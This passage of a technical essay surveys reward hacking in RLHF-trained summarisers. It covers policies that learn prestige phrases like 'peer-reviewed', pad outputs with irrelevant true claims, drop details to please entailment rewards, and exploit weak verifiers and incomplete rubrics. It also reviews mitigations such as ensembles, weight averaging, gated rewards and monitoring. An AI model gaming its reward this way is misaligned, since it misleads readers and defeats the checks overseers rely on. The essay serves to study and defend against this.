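Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. Following Gao and colleagues' design, they used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" model instead of human raters to label pairs of answers to general instructions. They trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on those labels, then optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against the ensembles. In some runs, they randomly flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

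With best-of-n, the gold score did not fall even at n = 12,500 when the team used the ensemble's minimum score, or its mean score minus a multiple of the variance. With flipped labels, the final gold score was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model, but using the mean alone led to overoptimisation. With PPO, the two cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, to avoid overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score.

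The labels probably explain much of the difference from Eisenstein and colleagues' findings. Randomly flipping labels weakens every preference without favouring any particular wording. In the invented example where summaries with "notably" won 62% of their pairs, flipping a quarter of the labels would lower that to 56% and halve the word's bonus. Human mistakes, however, can favour a particular style, as when Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers overlooked errors in confident text, and every member of an ensemble is trained on the same mistakes.

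As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, if the gold model also gave higher scores to summaries containing "landmark", the increase would have counted as a real improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and read what the policies wrote, so they could find patterns that a score alone would not reveal. They also trained each policy roughly to convergence, which gave it more time to find weaknesses in the reward. Their less favourable result is the better guide to prestige phrasing, which probably enters through human labels.

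### Averaging weights instead of scores

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, combine reward models in a different way. They fine-tune several from the same pretrained model, with different settings and the data in a different order. They then average the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts:

φ_WARM = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M) / M

The result is one reward model, which takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. Averaging works here because models fine-tuned from the same starting point have weights so close together that the weights between them also make good models. Without a shared starting point, averaging the weights of two neural networks would normally produce a useless model.

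In WARM's summarisation tests, a policy trained against the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against a single reward model, according to a metric the paper calls a preference oracle. In a separate test, scores from a control reward model not used in training rose at first and later fell. Averaging up to ten models raised the peak score and delayed the fall.

Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging weights keeps what all the runs have learned and weakens what only some have memorised. That should help with random labelling errors, which each run memorises differently. But if a consistent pattern in the labels favours the word "robust", all the runs would learn that preference, and by the same argument WARM should keep it. WARM also depends on shared pretraining, while Eisenstein and colleagues got their best results by varying the pretraining. *Preference learning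 in shades of gray* (2026) reviews the field and also concludes that neither ensembles nor weight averaging fully removes the weaknesses a policy can exploit.

### What the KL penalty charges for a phrase

The KL penalty limits overoptimisation of any reward model, but because it depends only on probabilities, the penalty for adding a single phrase can be small. If the supervised summariser writes "robust" in 1% of its summaries, a policy that always writes it and changes nothing else has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the summariser. At a coefficient of 0.05, the penalty is 0.23 points, however long the summaries are. If the reward model's bonus for "robust" is larger than that, always writing the word earns a higher penalised reward than never writing it.

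The penalty for garbled text is much larger. Stiennon and colleagues' overoptimised policy produced the phrase "despite tried reasonable compromise offer". If the supervised summariser would produce a phrase like that once in a billion summaries, a policy that wrote it every time would be penalised by about one point at the same coefficient. The penalty is therefore much better at preventing strange language than at preventing ordinary words that sound impressive.

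A developer could raise the coefficient until the phrase stops becoming more common, but this also limits real improvements. With the 0.49-point bonus from the "notably" example, the coefficient must be about 0.71 to keep the word's odds from more than doubling. If scores have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, the best policy at that setting gains only 1.4 points on average, about as much as picking the highest-scoring of eight summaries.

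Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can also fail if the reward model makes extreme errors often enough (a "heavy-tailed" distribution). A policy can then earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the model it started from. Suppose a one-in-a-million output receives 1,000 undeserved points. Producing it 1% of the time adds about 10 points to the average reward but moves the policy by less than 0.1 nats.

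The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light-tailed errors. In their theory, when errors are light-tailed and the penalty is weak enough, the best policy can become as useful as one likes. A verbal habit could still develop, because a prestige phrase is a small, frequent error that can spread while the summaries improve in other ways.

### Letting the reference move

Some researchers think that the usual penalty is already too strict. Algorithms such as PPO restrain the policy twice, through the KL penalty, which ties it to the supervised summariser π₀, and through the cap on each step, which ties it to its current version π_t. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that these restraints increasingly conflict as training goes on, because the policy has to stay close to two models that are moving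 apart. Good summaries that the supervised summariser would rarely write become hard to reach. Their method measures divergence from a blend of the two models instead:

π_ref ∝ π₀^α · π_t^(1−α)

A smaller α lets the reference follow the policy more closely. The table shows how often each policy's summaries of Reddit posts beat those of the model before reinforcement learning. The policies had 7 billion parameters. One language model supplied the rewards, and another judged the results.

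| Method | Qwen2 policy, GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Qwen2.5 policy, GPT-5.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 72.9% | 60.7% |
| GRPO | 83.0% | 68.3% |
| Blended reference | 98.3% | 80.1% |

These are large improvements, but no people judged the summaries. If the model that supplied the rewards and the model that evaluated the results both give higher scores to polished wording, part of the gain could come from that wording.

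The formula also gives a reason for caution. Once the policy settles, it no longer differs from π_t, and only the pull towards π₀ remains. If β is the overall penalty coefficient, the strength of that pull is αβ. In tests on a chatbot task, He and colleagues held α at 0.1 while varying β, and β at 0.05 while varying α. Together those values give a long-run coefficient of 0.005, a tenth of the one Stiennon and colleagues used. At that strength, even a bonus of 0.1 points would eventually put a phrase in nearly every summary, although training may stop well before then. (The method rescales rewards, so the bonus here is in standard deviations.)

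With α at zero, nothing keeps the policy close to its starting point. He et al. found that the chatbot's answers then became needlessly long, and 8% lacked the token that marks the end of an answer.

### Fixed rules against known tricks

Before preference-trained reward models became common, some developers dealt with reward hacking by writing a rule for each trick. Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2021), in *The Summary Loop*, trained a summariser on news articles without any human-written summaries. One part of the reward measured how well another model could use the summary to fill in keywords missing from the article, and the other measured fluency. During training the summariser discovered several ways to score well with bad summaries, so the team deducted two points whenever a summary broke one of three rules:

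- It must not repeat any sequence of three words.
- It must end properly instead of running into the length limit.
- It must not follow a fixed template.

The third rule is the most relevant to stock phrases. At one stage the summariser wrote only sentences of the form "X talks with Y about the Z" and filled the gaps with names and keywords from the article, often inaccurately. The team kept the last 100 summaries and applied the penalty if any word filled the same position in more than half of them.

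The two-point penalty was heavy, since the finished summariser's average coverage and fluency imply a total score of about 2.6. The rules curbed the faults they targeted, and only 2% of the final summaries repeated themselves, 5% did not end properly and 2.5% followed a template. But the summaries were still unreliable. When one of the researchers checked 200 of them against their articles, 24% contained inaccurate information.

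The template rule would catch a summariser that opened most summaries with "Notably". It would miss one that alternated between "Notably" and "Importantly", or one that put "robust evidence" in a different place each time. Counting a phrase anywhere in the summary would catch the last of these. A developer could also penalise "peer-reviewed" only when the source doesn't mention peer review, whereas a fixed bonus or penalty for the word would apply regardless of the source.

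### Counting phrases as training proceeds

None of these methods guarantees that a phrase will not spread, so the developer also needs to monitor the policy's outputs during training. Eisenstein and colleagues plotted features such as length against training steps, alongside the values for preferred and rejected texts in the preference data. The same comparison works for phrases. If "robust" appears in 1.2% of preferred summaries and 1.0% of rejected ones, a policy that uses it in 6% of its summaries is using it far more often than the raters' preferences justify.

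Summaries whose source contains the word or an equivalent are worth counting separately, because a rise in justified uses may be harmless. The list of phrases should also grow during training. To find new candidates, a developer can rank words by how much more often the current policy uses them than the supervised summariser does, much as Juzek and Ward did with their two models. The phrases with the highest exposure, meaning those that the policy already writes fairly often and the scorer rewards, need the closest attention.

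Small samples can miss an early rise. In 1,000 summaries from each version, a rise from 1% to 2% means about 10 uses against 20, which could be chance. With 5,000 summaries each, it means about 50 against 100, which is very unlikely to be chance. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, so for an opening word such as "Notably", the developer can skip sampling and average the word's probability at the start of the summary over a few hundred sources. That would show a rise from 0.01% to 0.1%, long before the word became noticeable in the outputs.

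### A second scorer and a human reader

A rising training score is poor evidence of progress, so the developer should compare it with the results of a scorer not used in training. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), a survey of rewards for reasoning models, links the policy's drift away from familiar texts to another weakness, that small changes in wording can alter a score considerably.

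The second scorer should be as different as possible from the first. Eisenstein and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of a preference dataset and used one to train the policy. The two models' scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. But both models had the same kind of pretraining, so the gap probably understated the reward hacking. In Eisenstein and colleagues' own reinforcement learning runs, the PaLM 2 judge's scores showed more reward hacking than those of the T5 judge trained on the same data as the reward models.

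An ensemble provides a further signal without any extra scoring, because its members' scores can diverge. When Coste and colleagues optimised the mean score, the variance between members rose by a factor of two and a half to three during training. A widening gap between scorers or members is a reason to stop and investigate. The absence of a gap is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, since scorers that all reward the word "landmark" will continue to agree.

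Someone also has to read the summaries alongside their sources. If a habit affects 5% of summaries, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. A reader may need several examples to recognise the habit, though, and a sample of 200 would contain about ten. It also helps to read the summaries that score highest in training and those on which the two scorers disagree most. The random sample is still necessary because a phrase that raises both scores won't stand out in the other two groups.

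### New labels for current outputs

If these checks find a problem, the developer can return to an earlier version of the policy, or collect new preference labels on the policy's current outputs and retrain the reward model. Retraining this way changes the training data, but only in response to a habit that has already appeared. Ramé and colleagues note that such labels can make a reward model more reliable but require a continuing supply of annotators and computing power. Coste and colleagues collected all their labels in advance and leave open whether ensembles would help as much when the reward model is regularly retrained.

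New labels can correct a bonus that came from confounding. Once the policy adds "notably" to both good and bad summaries, the word no longer helps predict which summary is more faithful. Pairs in which only one summary contains the word then reduce its bonus in the same way that ties do.

The reward model can learn about "notably" from a labelled pair only if one summary has the word and the other does not. Half of random pairs meet this condition when half of the policy's summaries contain the word, but only 2% do when 99% contain it. Pairing the policy's summaries with older ones from the supervised summariser would produce more pairs that differ in the word, but it could recreate the confounding, because the newer summaries may be better for other reasons. It is safer to label pairs early in training, or to delete the word from one summary in some of the pairs.

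Developers sometimes save money by labelling only the pairs on which an ensemble disagrees. That would leave out pairs where the same phrase raises every member's score, so the new data should also include randomly chosen pairs.

New labels also can't correct a preference that the raters hold. Ziegler and colleagues kept retraining their reward model, but their policy still learned to copy whole sentences. If raters continue to miss errors in confident summaries, the reward model will learn the same mistake from the new labels.

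## Rewarding faithfulness directly

A developer can also make faithfulness part of the reward by having a separate model, the verifier, check each summary against its source. An invented credential then lowers the reward even if raters liked it. The idea predates the preference-trained summarisers of 2019 and 2020. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), a survey, describes a 2018 summariser whose reward was a score for whether the source implied the summary. Such rewards can make summaries more faithful, but a policy can also exploit them by leaving out details or adding true but unnecessary statements.

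### Three ways to check a summary

A textual entailment classifier estimates the probability that the source implies the summary. It needs only one forward pass, so it is fast enough to run on every summary during training. But it gives one number for the whole summary, which does not show whether "peer-reviewed" or "robust" caused a low score.

Question answering compares facts one at a time. A program turns the summary into questions, such as "How many nurses preferred 12-hour shifts?", and answers each one from the summary and again from the source. A mismatch shows which words are wrong, so training can penalise only those words. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) point out in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* that this is much slower, because a model has to write all the questions and answers. The method may also miss claims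 strengthened by words like "robust", because the questions tend to be about names, numbers and things.

The third method splits the summary into short claims and checks each against the source. *MaxIM* (2026), a paper on summarising text that arrives in stages, prompts a language model to label each claim "entailed" if the source fully supports it, "contradicted" if it conflicts with or distorts the source, and "neutral" if the source does not support it. The share of claims labelled "entailed" can serve as a faithfulness score.

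### Checking summary B

Summary B of the nurse survey reads: "A landmark peer-reviewed study reveals a robust preference for 12-hour shifts among nurses." The source reports only that 26 of 42 nurses at one hospital preferred 12-hour shifts. A careful claim check would give these results:

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A study looked at nurses' shift preferences | Entailed | The source reports such a survey |
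| The study is a landmark | Neutral | The source does not mention its standing |
| The study is peer-reviewed | Neutral | The source does not mention peer review |
| Nurses preferred 12-hour shifts | Entailed, if it refers to the nurses surveyed | 26 of 42 did |
| The preference is robust | Neutral or contradicted | The majority is modest and the sample small |

Two of the five claims pass, so the summary scores 40%. If the verifier takes "nurses" to mean nurses in general, only one claim passes and the score is 20%.

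Summary A scores 100% for faithfulness with or without "Notably" in front, because the word adds no claim to check. A faithfulness reward therefore does not remove any bonus the reward model gives to purely stylistic phrases.

The result for "robust" depends on how the model splits the sentence. If it writes "The study found a preference for 12-hour shifts", it drops the adjective and the verifier can't check it. "Peer-reviewed" is easier to separate because it states a fact of its own. A developer could reduce the risk of losing such words by telling the model to write a separate claim for every word that describes the strength of the evidence.

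### An entailment reward for news summaries

Roit and colleagues trained summarisers on XSum, the dataset of BBC articles in which Maynez and colleagues had found so many hallucinations. The reward for a summary y was

(1 − α) · ln P(y) − α · ln(π(y|x) / π_sft(y|x))

where P(y) is the classifier's probability that the article entails the summary. The second term is the usual penalty for moving away from the supervised summariser. Dividing by 1 − α gives the KL-penalised objective with ln P(y) as the reward and λ = α/(1 − α), so the exponential tilting formula applies:

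π*(y|x) ∝ π_sft(y|x) · P(y)^((1 − α)/α)

The exponent is 9 when α is 0.1 and 4 when α is 0.2. If adding "peer-reviewed" to a summary lowers P from 0.95 to 0.60, the best policy makes that version about 63 times less likely relative to the version without it at α = 0.1, and about 6 times less likely at α = 0.2. If the classifier does not detect the phrase, P stays the same and so does the relative likelihood of the two versions.

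The table compares the supervised summariser with two trained policies, all with 11 billion parameters. Three people rated each of 100 summaries per version.

| Measure | Supervised | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the classifier | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Supported, according to people | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Contains the important information, according to people | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
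| Concise, according to people | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

The classifier's scores overstate how faithful the trained policies are, because the same classifier supplied the reward. The human ratings are better evidence, and their rise from 27.3% to 56.6% is too large to be due to chance, even with only 100 summaries. A question-answering measure not used in training also rose, from 41.1 to 54.8. The two policies differed in how randomly they sampled words as well as in α, so the table does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

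The team also used the classifier more simply, to remove unsupported summaries from the training data before repeating the supervised training. People judged 31.3% of the resulting summaries to be supported, barely more than before. Reinforcement learning with the same classifier raised that share much more.

A comparison on Reddit posts suggests that training on human preferences does little to improve faithfulness. The classifier judged 94.6% of the summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' policy to be entailed, against 94.1% for Roit and colleagues' supervised summariser and 99.4% for their entailment-trained policy. The preference-trained policy also wrote the longest summaries, averaging 37 tokens, compared with 28 and 27 for the other two. The policies started from different models, so the comparison is only rough.

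### Shorter summaries with fewer numbers

An entailment reward gives no credit for including information. If a summary makes k claims and the source supports each with an independent probability p, the log probability that the source supports them all is k ln p, which falls with every added claim. At p = 0.95, deleting any claim raises the reward by about 0.05 points. Only the KL penalty counteracts this pressure to drop details.

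Roit and colleagues' summaries became 18% shorter at α = 0.1. The team also compared summaries from different stages of training at α = 0.2 and examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label changed, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 cases, the later version dropped a detail such as a place or a time. In 13, it was vaguer, for example saying that astronauts had "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". In another 16, it changed the main claim.

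These cuts seem to have helped, since people rated the shorter summaries as more concise and more likely to contain the important information. But the smallest model tested, with 220 million parameters, cut its summaries much further, to about half the length of the human-written ones.

Eisenstein and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained a 770-million-parameter policy on XSum with entailment rewards. The summaries quickly became shorter, and numbers became rarer. This happened with each member of the ensemble and with the full ensemble. In Roit and colleagues' tests, the average summary length of a policy of the same size changed only slightly. The teams used different classifiers and training settings, and a stronger KL penalty may explain the difference.

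In the nurse survey, the details at risk are "26 of 42" and "at one hospital". "Nurses at one hospital preferred 12-hour shifts" is faithful but omits the size of the majority. "Nurses preferred 12-hour shifts" overgeneralises in the way that Peters and Chin-Yee found in chatbots' summaries, but a verifier might accept it because the source reports nurses with that preference.

An obvious remedy is to reward completeness as well. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) used GRPO with rewards for claim precision (the share of a summary's claims that are supported) and claim recall (the share of necessary claims that the summary includes). Both improved on two sets of clinical summaries. A separate GPT-5 evaluation of one set also showed fewer omissions and hallucinations than before the training.

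### True claims that nobody needs

Rewarding the number of supported claims creates the opposite problem. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) points out that an answer can be detailed and factual while having little to do with the question. Its own training method, FactGRPO, combines three rewards:

S/(1 + T) + λ_len · ln(1 + S) + λ_llm · J

T is the number of claims in the answer, S is the number that the evidence supports, and J is an LLM judge's relevance score. The λs here are weights, unrelated to the KL coefficient. The middle term rewards detail, but the released version of the method sets its weight to zero.

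Even without that term, adding a supported claim always raises S/(1 + T). If the summary "A peer-reviewed study found that 26 of 42 nurses preferred 12-hour shifts" counts as two claims, one of them supported and the other the invented "peer-reviewed", it scores 1/3, or 0.33. Adding five trivial supported claims, such as "The nurses work at a hospital" and "Their work involves shifts", raises its score to 6/8, or 0.75. Summary A, which contains two supported claims and nothing else, scores only 2/3, or 0.67.

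Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) examined this reward in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, which tried to reproduce five methods for making models more factual. The tasks were writing biographies and answering questions, not summarising, and web searches supplied the evidence for the long answers. FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of supported but irrelevant claims in a biography, and 36% of the biographies from their FactGRPO model contained at least one such claim. The relevance judge made little difference because the factual term dominated the reward.

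Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, but their results are better evidence that the reward has a loophole than that the policy exploited it. Among the methods that wrote full biographies, between 36% and 46% of outputs contained irrelevant claims, with FactGRPO at the bottom of that range. Biographies with more irrelevant claims probably also had more claims overall, which alone raises the reward. The team could run only about a tenth of the published amount of training, and the reward stayed flat throughout, so the policy had not had much chance to exploit the loophole.

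Trained from the same starting model, the five methods produced almost no significant improvements over it. The exceptions were a small gain for FactGRPO after irrelevant claims were removed, and an apparent gain that was an artefact of one method's very short answers.

Padding should be easier for a summariser than for a model writing a biography from memory, because the summariser can copy true sentences from the source. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) studies this problem in long answers based on retrieved documents. GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same credit, so it can reinforce copied or empty sentences along with the good ones around them. Among sentences whose probability changed in training, the probability rose for 75.5% of those that the model had written itself and grounded in the documents, 72.0% of the copied ones and 58.8% of the empty ones.

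The paper proposes giving each sentence its own credit. In one example, an answer that receives full marks contains one grounded, one copied and one empty sentence. Ordinary GRPO reinforces all three, while the new method reinforces the first and discourages the other two. In a summary, this could penalise a sentence for using the phrase "peer-reviewed" without penalising the accurate sentences around it.

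### Rubrics that reward completeness

A rubric is a list of criteria written for one particular prompt, such as "gives the number of nurses surveyed". A verifier decides whether the output meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the verifier accepts that the output meets it and 0 if not. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied these rewards in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, using either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models that were not used in training served as a reference panel.

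Before training, the weak verifier wrongly accepted 10.3% of all criteria in medicine and 19.8% in science, while the strong verifier wrongly accepted about 5% in both fields. Every 25 training steps, the team then checked the criteria that each policy had newly satisfied and counted those that all three panel members rejected.

| Verifier used in training | Newly accepted criteria that the panel rejected: medicine | Science |
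|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

A verifier's average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how often it will be wrong on what the policy learns to write. With the weak verifier, most of the late gains were errors. Both verifiers made similar mistakes. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, only implied what it required, or made a statement on roughly the right topic. A faithfulness verifier that made the last of these mistakes would probably accept "robust preference", because the source is about a preference.

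The team also found a warning sign that doesn't require the panel. They measured how much lower a probability the policy assigned to good answers when it was not given the rubric. This gap narrowed while training was working. With the weak verifier, it stopped narrowing at about the time the panel's scores peaked, even though the training reward kept rising.

A strong verifier did not solve the problem, because the rubrics themselves were incomplete. When the panel judged medical answers by the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. The changes in their scores, on a seven-point scale, explain why:

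| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. Rubric writers can easily list the facts that should appear, but not every way an answer could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a plausible explanation, since they did not retrain the model with different weights. They also ran each setting only once, and every judge was a language model.

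Rubric criteria that sound reasonable for most sources can reward unfaithful summaries. For example, "explains why the findings matter" would reward a sentence about clinical implications whether or not the source discusses any. The rubric could also include "claims no credential or implication that the source does not mention", but this criterion would need enough weight to matter.

### Adding, gating or constraining

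Most developers want summaries to be readable as well as faithful, so they need to combine a faithfulness score F with a score Q from a preference-trained reward model. The simplest combination is a weighted sum, wF + (1 − w)Q. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a general reward, weighted at 0.1, to several factual scores. Even a small weight can matter if the reward model's scores vary by several points while the factual scores stay between 0 and 1.

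A gate instead sets the reward to zero if the summary fails the faithfulness check, and counts Q only if it passes. The next table applies both methods to an invented summary of a longer report on the nurses. The summary makes nine supported claims. Q runs from 0 to 1, the sum uses equal weights, and the gate requires support for every claim.

| Phrase added | Supported claims | Q | Weighted sum | Gate |
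|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| "Peer-reviewed" | 9 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0 |
| "Notably" | 9 of 9 | 0.55 | 0.775 | 0.55 |

Under the weighted sum, the unsupported credential loses 0.05 points and gains 0.10, so the policy should learn to add it. The gate removes that incentive. Multiplying the scores instead would leave it in place, because the summary would score 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63 with the credential and only 0.50 without it.

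Raising w can fix this case but not every case. Here, the faithfulness score needs more than two-thirds of the weight before adding the credential lowers the total score. In a summary with 19 supported claims, it needs more than 80%, because one bad claim lowers F by only a twentieth. In a very short summary like A, equal weights are enough. A weighted sum therefore penalises an invented claim least in long summaries, where readers are also least likely to notice it.

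Both methods leave in place any bonus the reward model gives "Notably", so a developer who wants to discourage the word would also need a reward model corrected for style.

A gate can leave the policy with nothing to learn from. If only one summary in ten passes, 43% of GRPO groups of eight will contain no passing summary. Every reward in those groups is zero, so the policy can't tell which summary came closest. When some summaries pass and others fail, however, their rewards differ sharply. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), which uses a gated reward for medical reasoning, argues that this gives GRPO a clearer signal. In the study of clinical summaries, gating gave about the same final results in fewer passes through the data.

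*LazyMem* (2026), a system that selects information for an AI agent's memory, softens the gate by grading faithfulness from 0 to 2. Content graded 0 receives no reward, and content graded 1 or 2 receives the sum of its faithfulness and usefulness scores. This gives the policy more to learn from, but grade 1 covers content that is imprecise yet grounded in the source. A verifier could give "robust preference" a 1, and a style bonus could then outweigh the lower faithfulness grade, as in an ordinary sum.

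The third option is a constraint: maximise Q on condition that average faithfulness stays above a target τ, such as 0.98. One standard way to do this is to train on Q + μF and adjust μ as training proceeds:

μ ← max(0, μ + η(τ − average F))

Here η sets the size of each adjustment. When summaries fall short of the target, μ rises, which increases the penalty for unsupported claims. In the table's example, adding "peer-reviewed" lowers the total reward once μ exceeds 2. The developer no longer has to guess the right weight. However, a constraint on the average still allows some unsupported claims, and the policy maximises its reward by making them where they raise the score most. None of the studies described here tested a constraint on a summariser, so its practical value is unclear.

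### When the verifier is wrong

The main objection to a gate is that it depends on the accuracy of its verifier. If the verifier accepts "peer-reviewed", the policy gets the full style bonus with no penalty. Random mistakes do limited harm. In the table's example, the phrase earns 0.70 when the verifier misses it and nothing when the verifier catches it, so adding it everywhere raises the average reward only if the verifier misses it more than about 71% of the time. But mistakes are seldom random, and a policy that learns which kinds of source or wording the verifier misjudges can add the phrase only in those cases.

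Roit and colleagues' classifier had this kind of weakness. People rejected 39 of 100 summaries from the policy trained at α = 0.1. In 28 cases the reason was a local addition, most often a name, number, place or role that the article did not mention. One summary called a man an ambassador, though the article never stated his job. The classifier had accepted most of these additions. Roit and colleagues suspect that it relied on facts learned in training, in which case it would tend to accept an added credential that was true or merely plausible.

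Gehrmann tested how well general language models verify summaries. He used several of them to classify each of 7,793 summaries as attributable to its article or not, and compared the results with human labels. The models matched the labels 70% to 74% of the time. Their correlation with the labels was at most 0.50, compared with 0.59 for an older classifier trained specifically on this kind of data.

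Unreliable labels may explain much of those low accuracies, since human raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time. The specialised classifier may also have learned the habits of these particular raters, and Gehrmann treats the question as open. It is more worrying that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries, far more often than people did. If they share their mistakes, requiring both to accept a summary adds little protection, just as an ensemble of reward models doesn't remove a bonus that all its members give.

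Verifiers can also be too strict. In Amatya and colleagues' study, two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, the automatic checker was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. This may be partly because web searches do not always find the evidence, which matters less when the source is a single document. But under a strict gate, even a low rate of false rejections can fail many faithful summaries that contain several claims. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, a faithful summary with two claims passes 90% of the time and one with nine claims passes 63% of the time. The gate then rewards short summaries, as the entailment reward did.

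Gehrmann also cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This is another reason to evaluate the summaries with a scorer that was not used in training.

Developers can also look for weaknesses before training. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) found signs that superficial cues influence the metrics researchers use to check summaries. The study collected word pairs that were unusually common in the top-scoring fifth of summaries, and added phrases with no factual content to the end of other summaries to see whether their scores rose. A developer can test a verifier in a similar way, using the same counterfactual pairs that reveal a reward model's bias towards a phrase.
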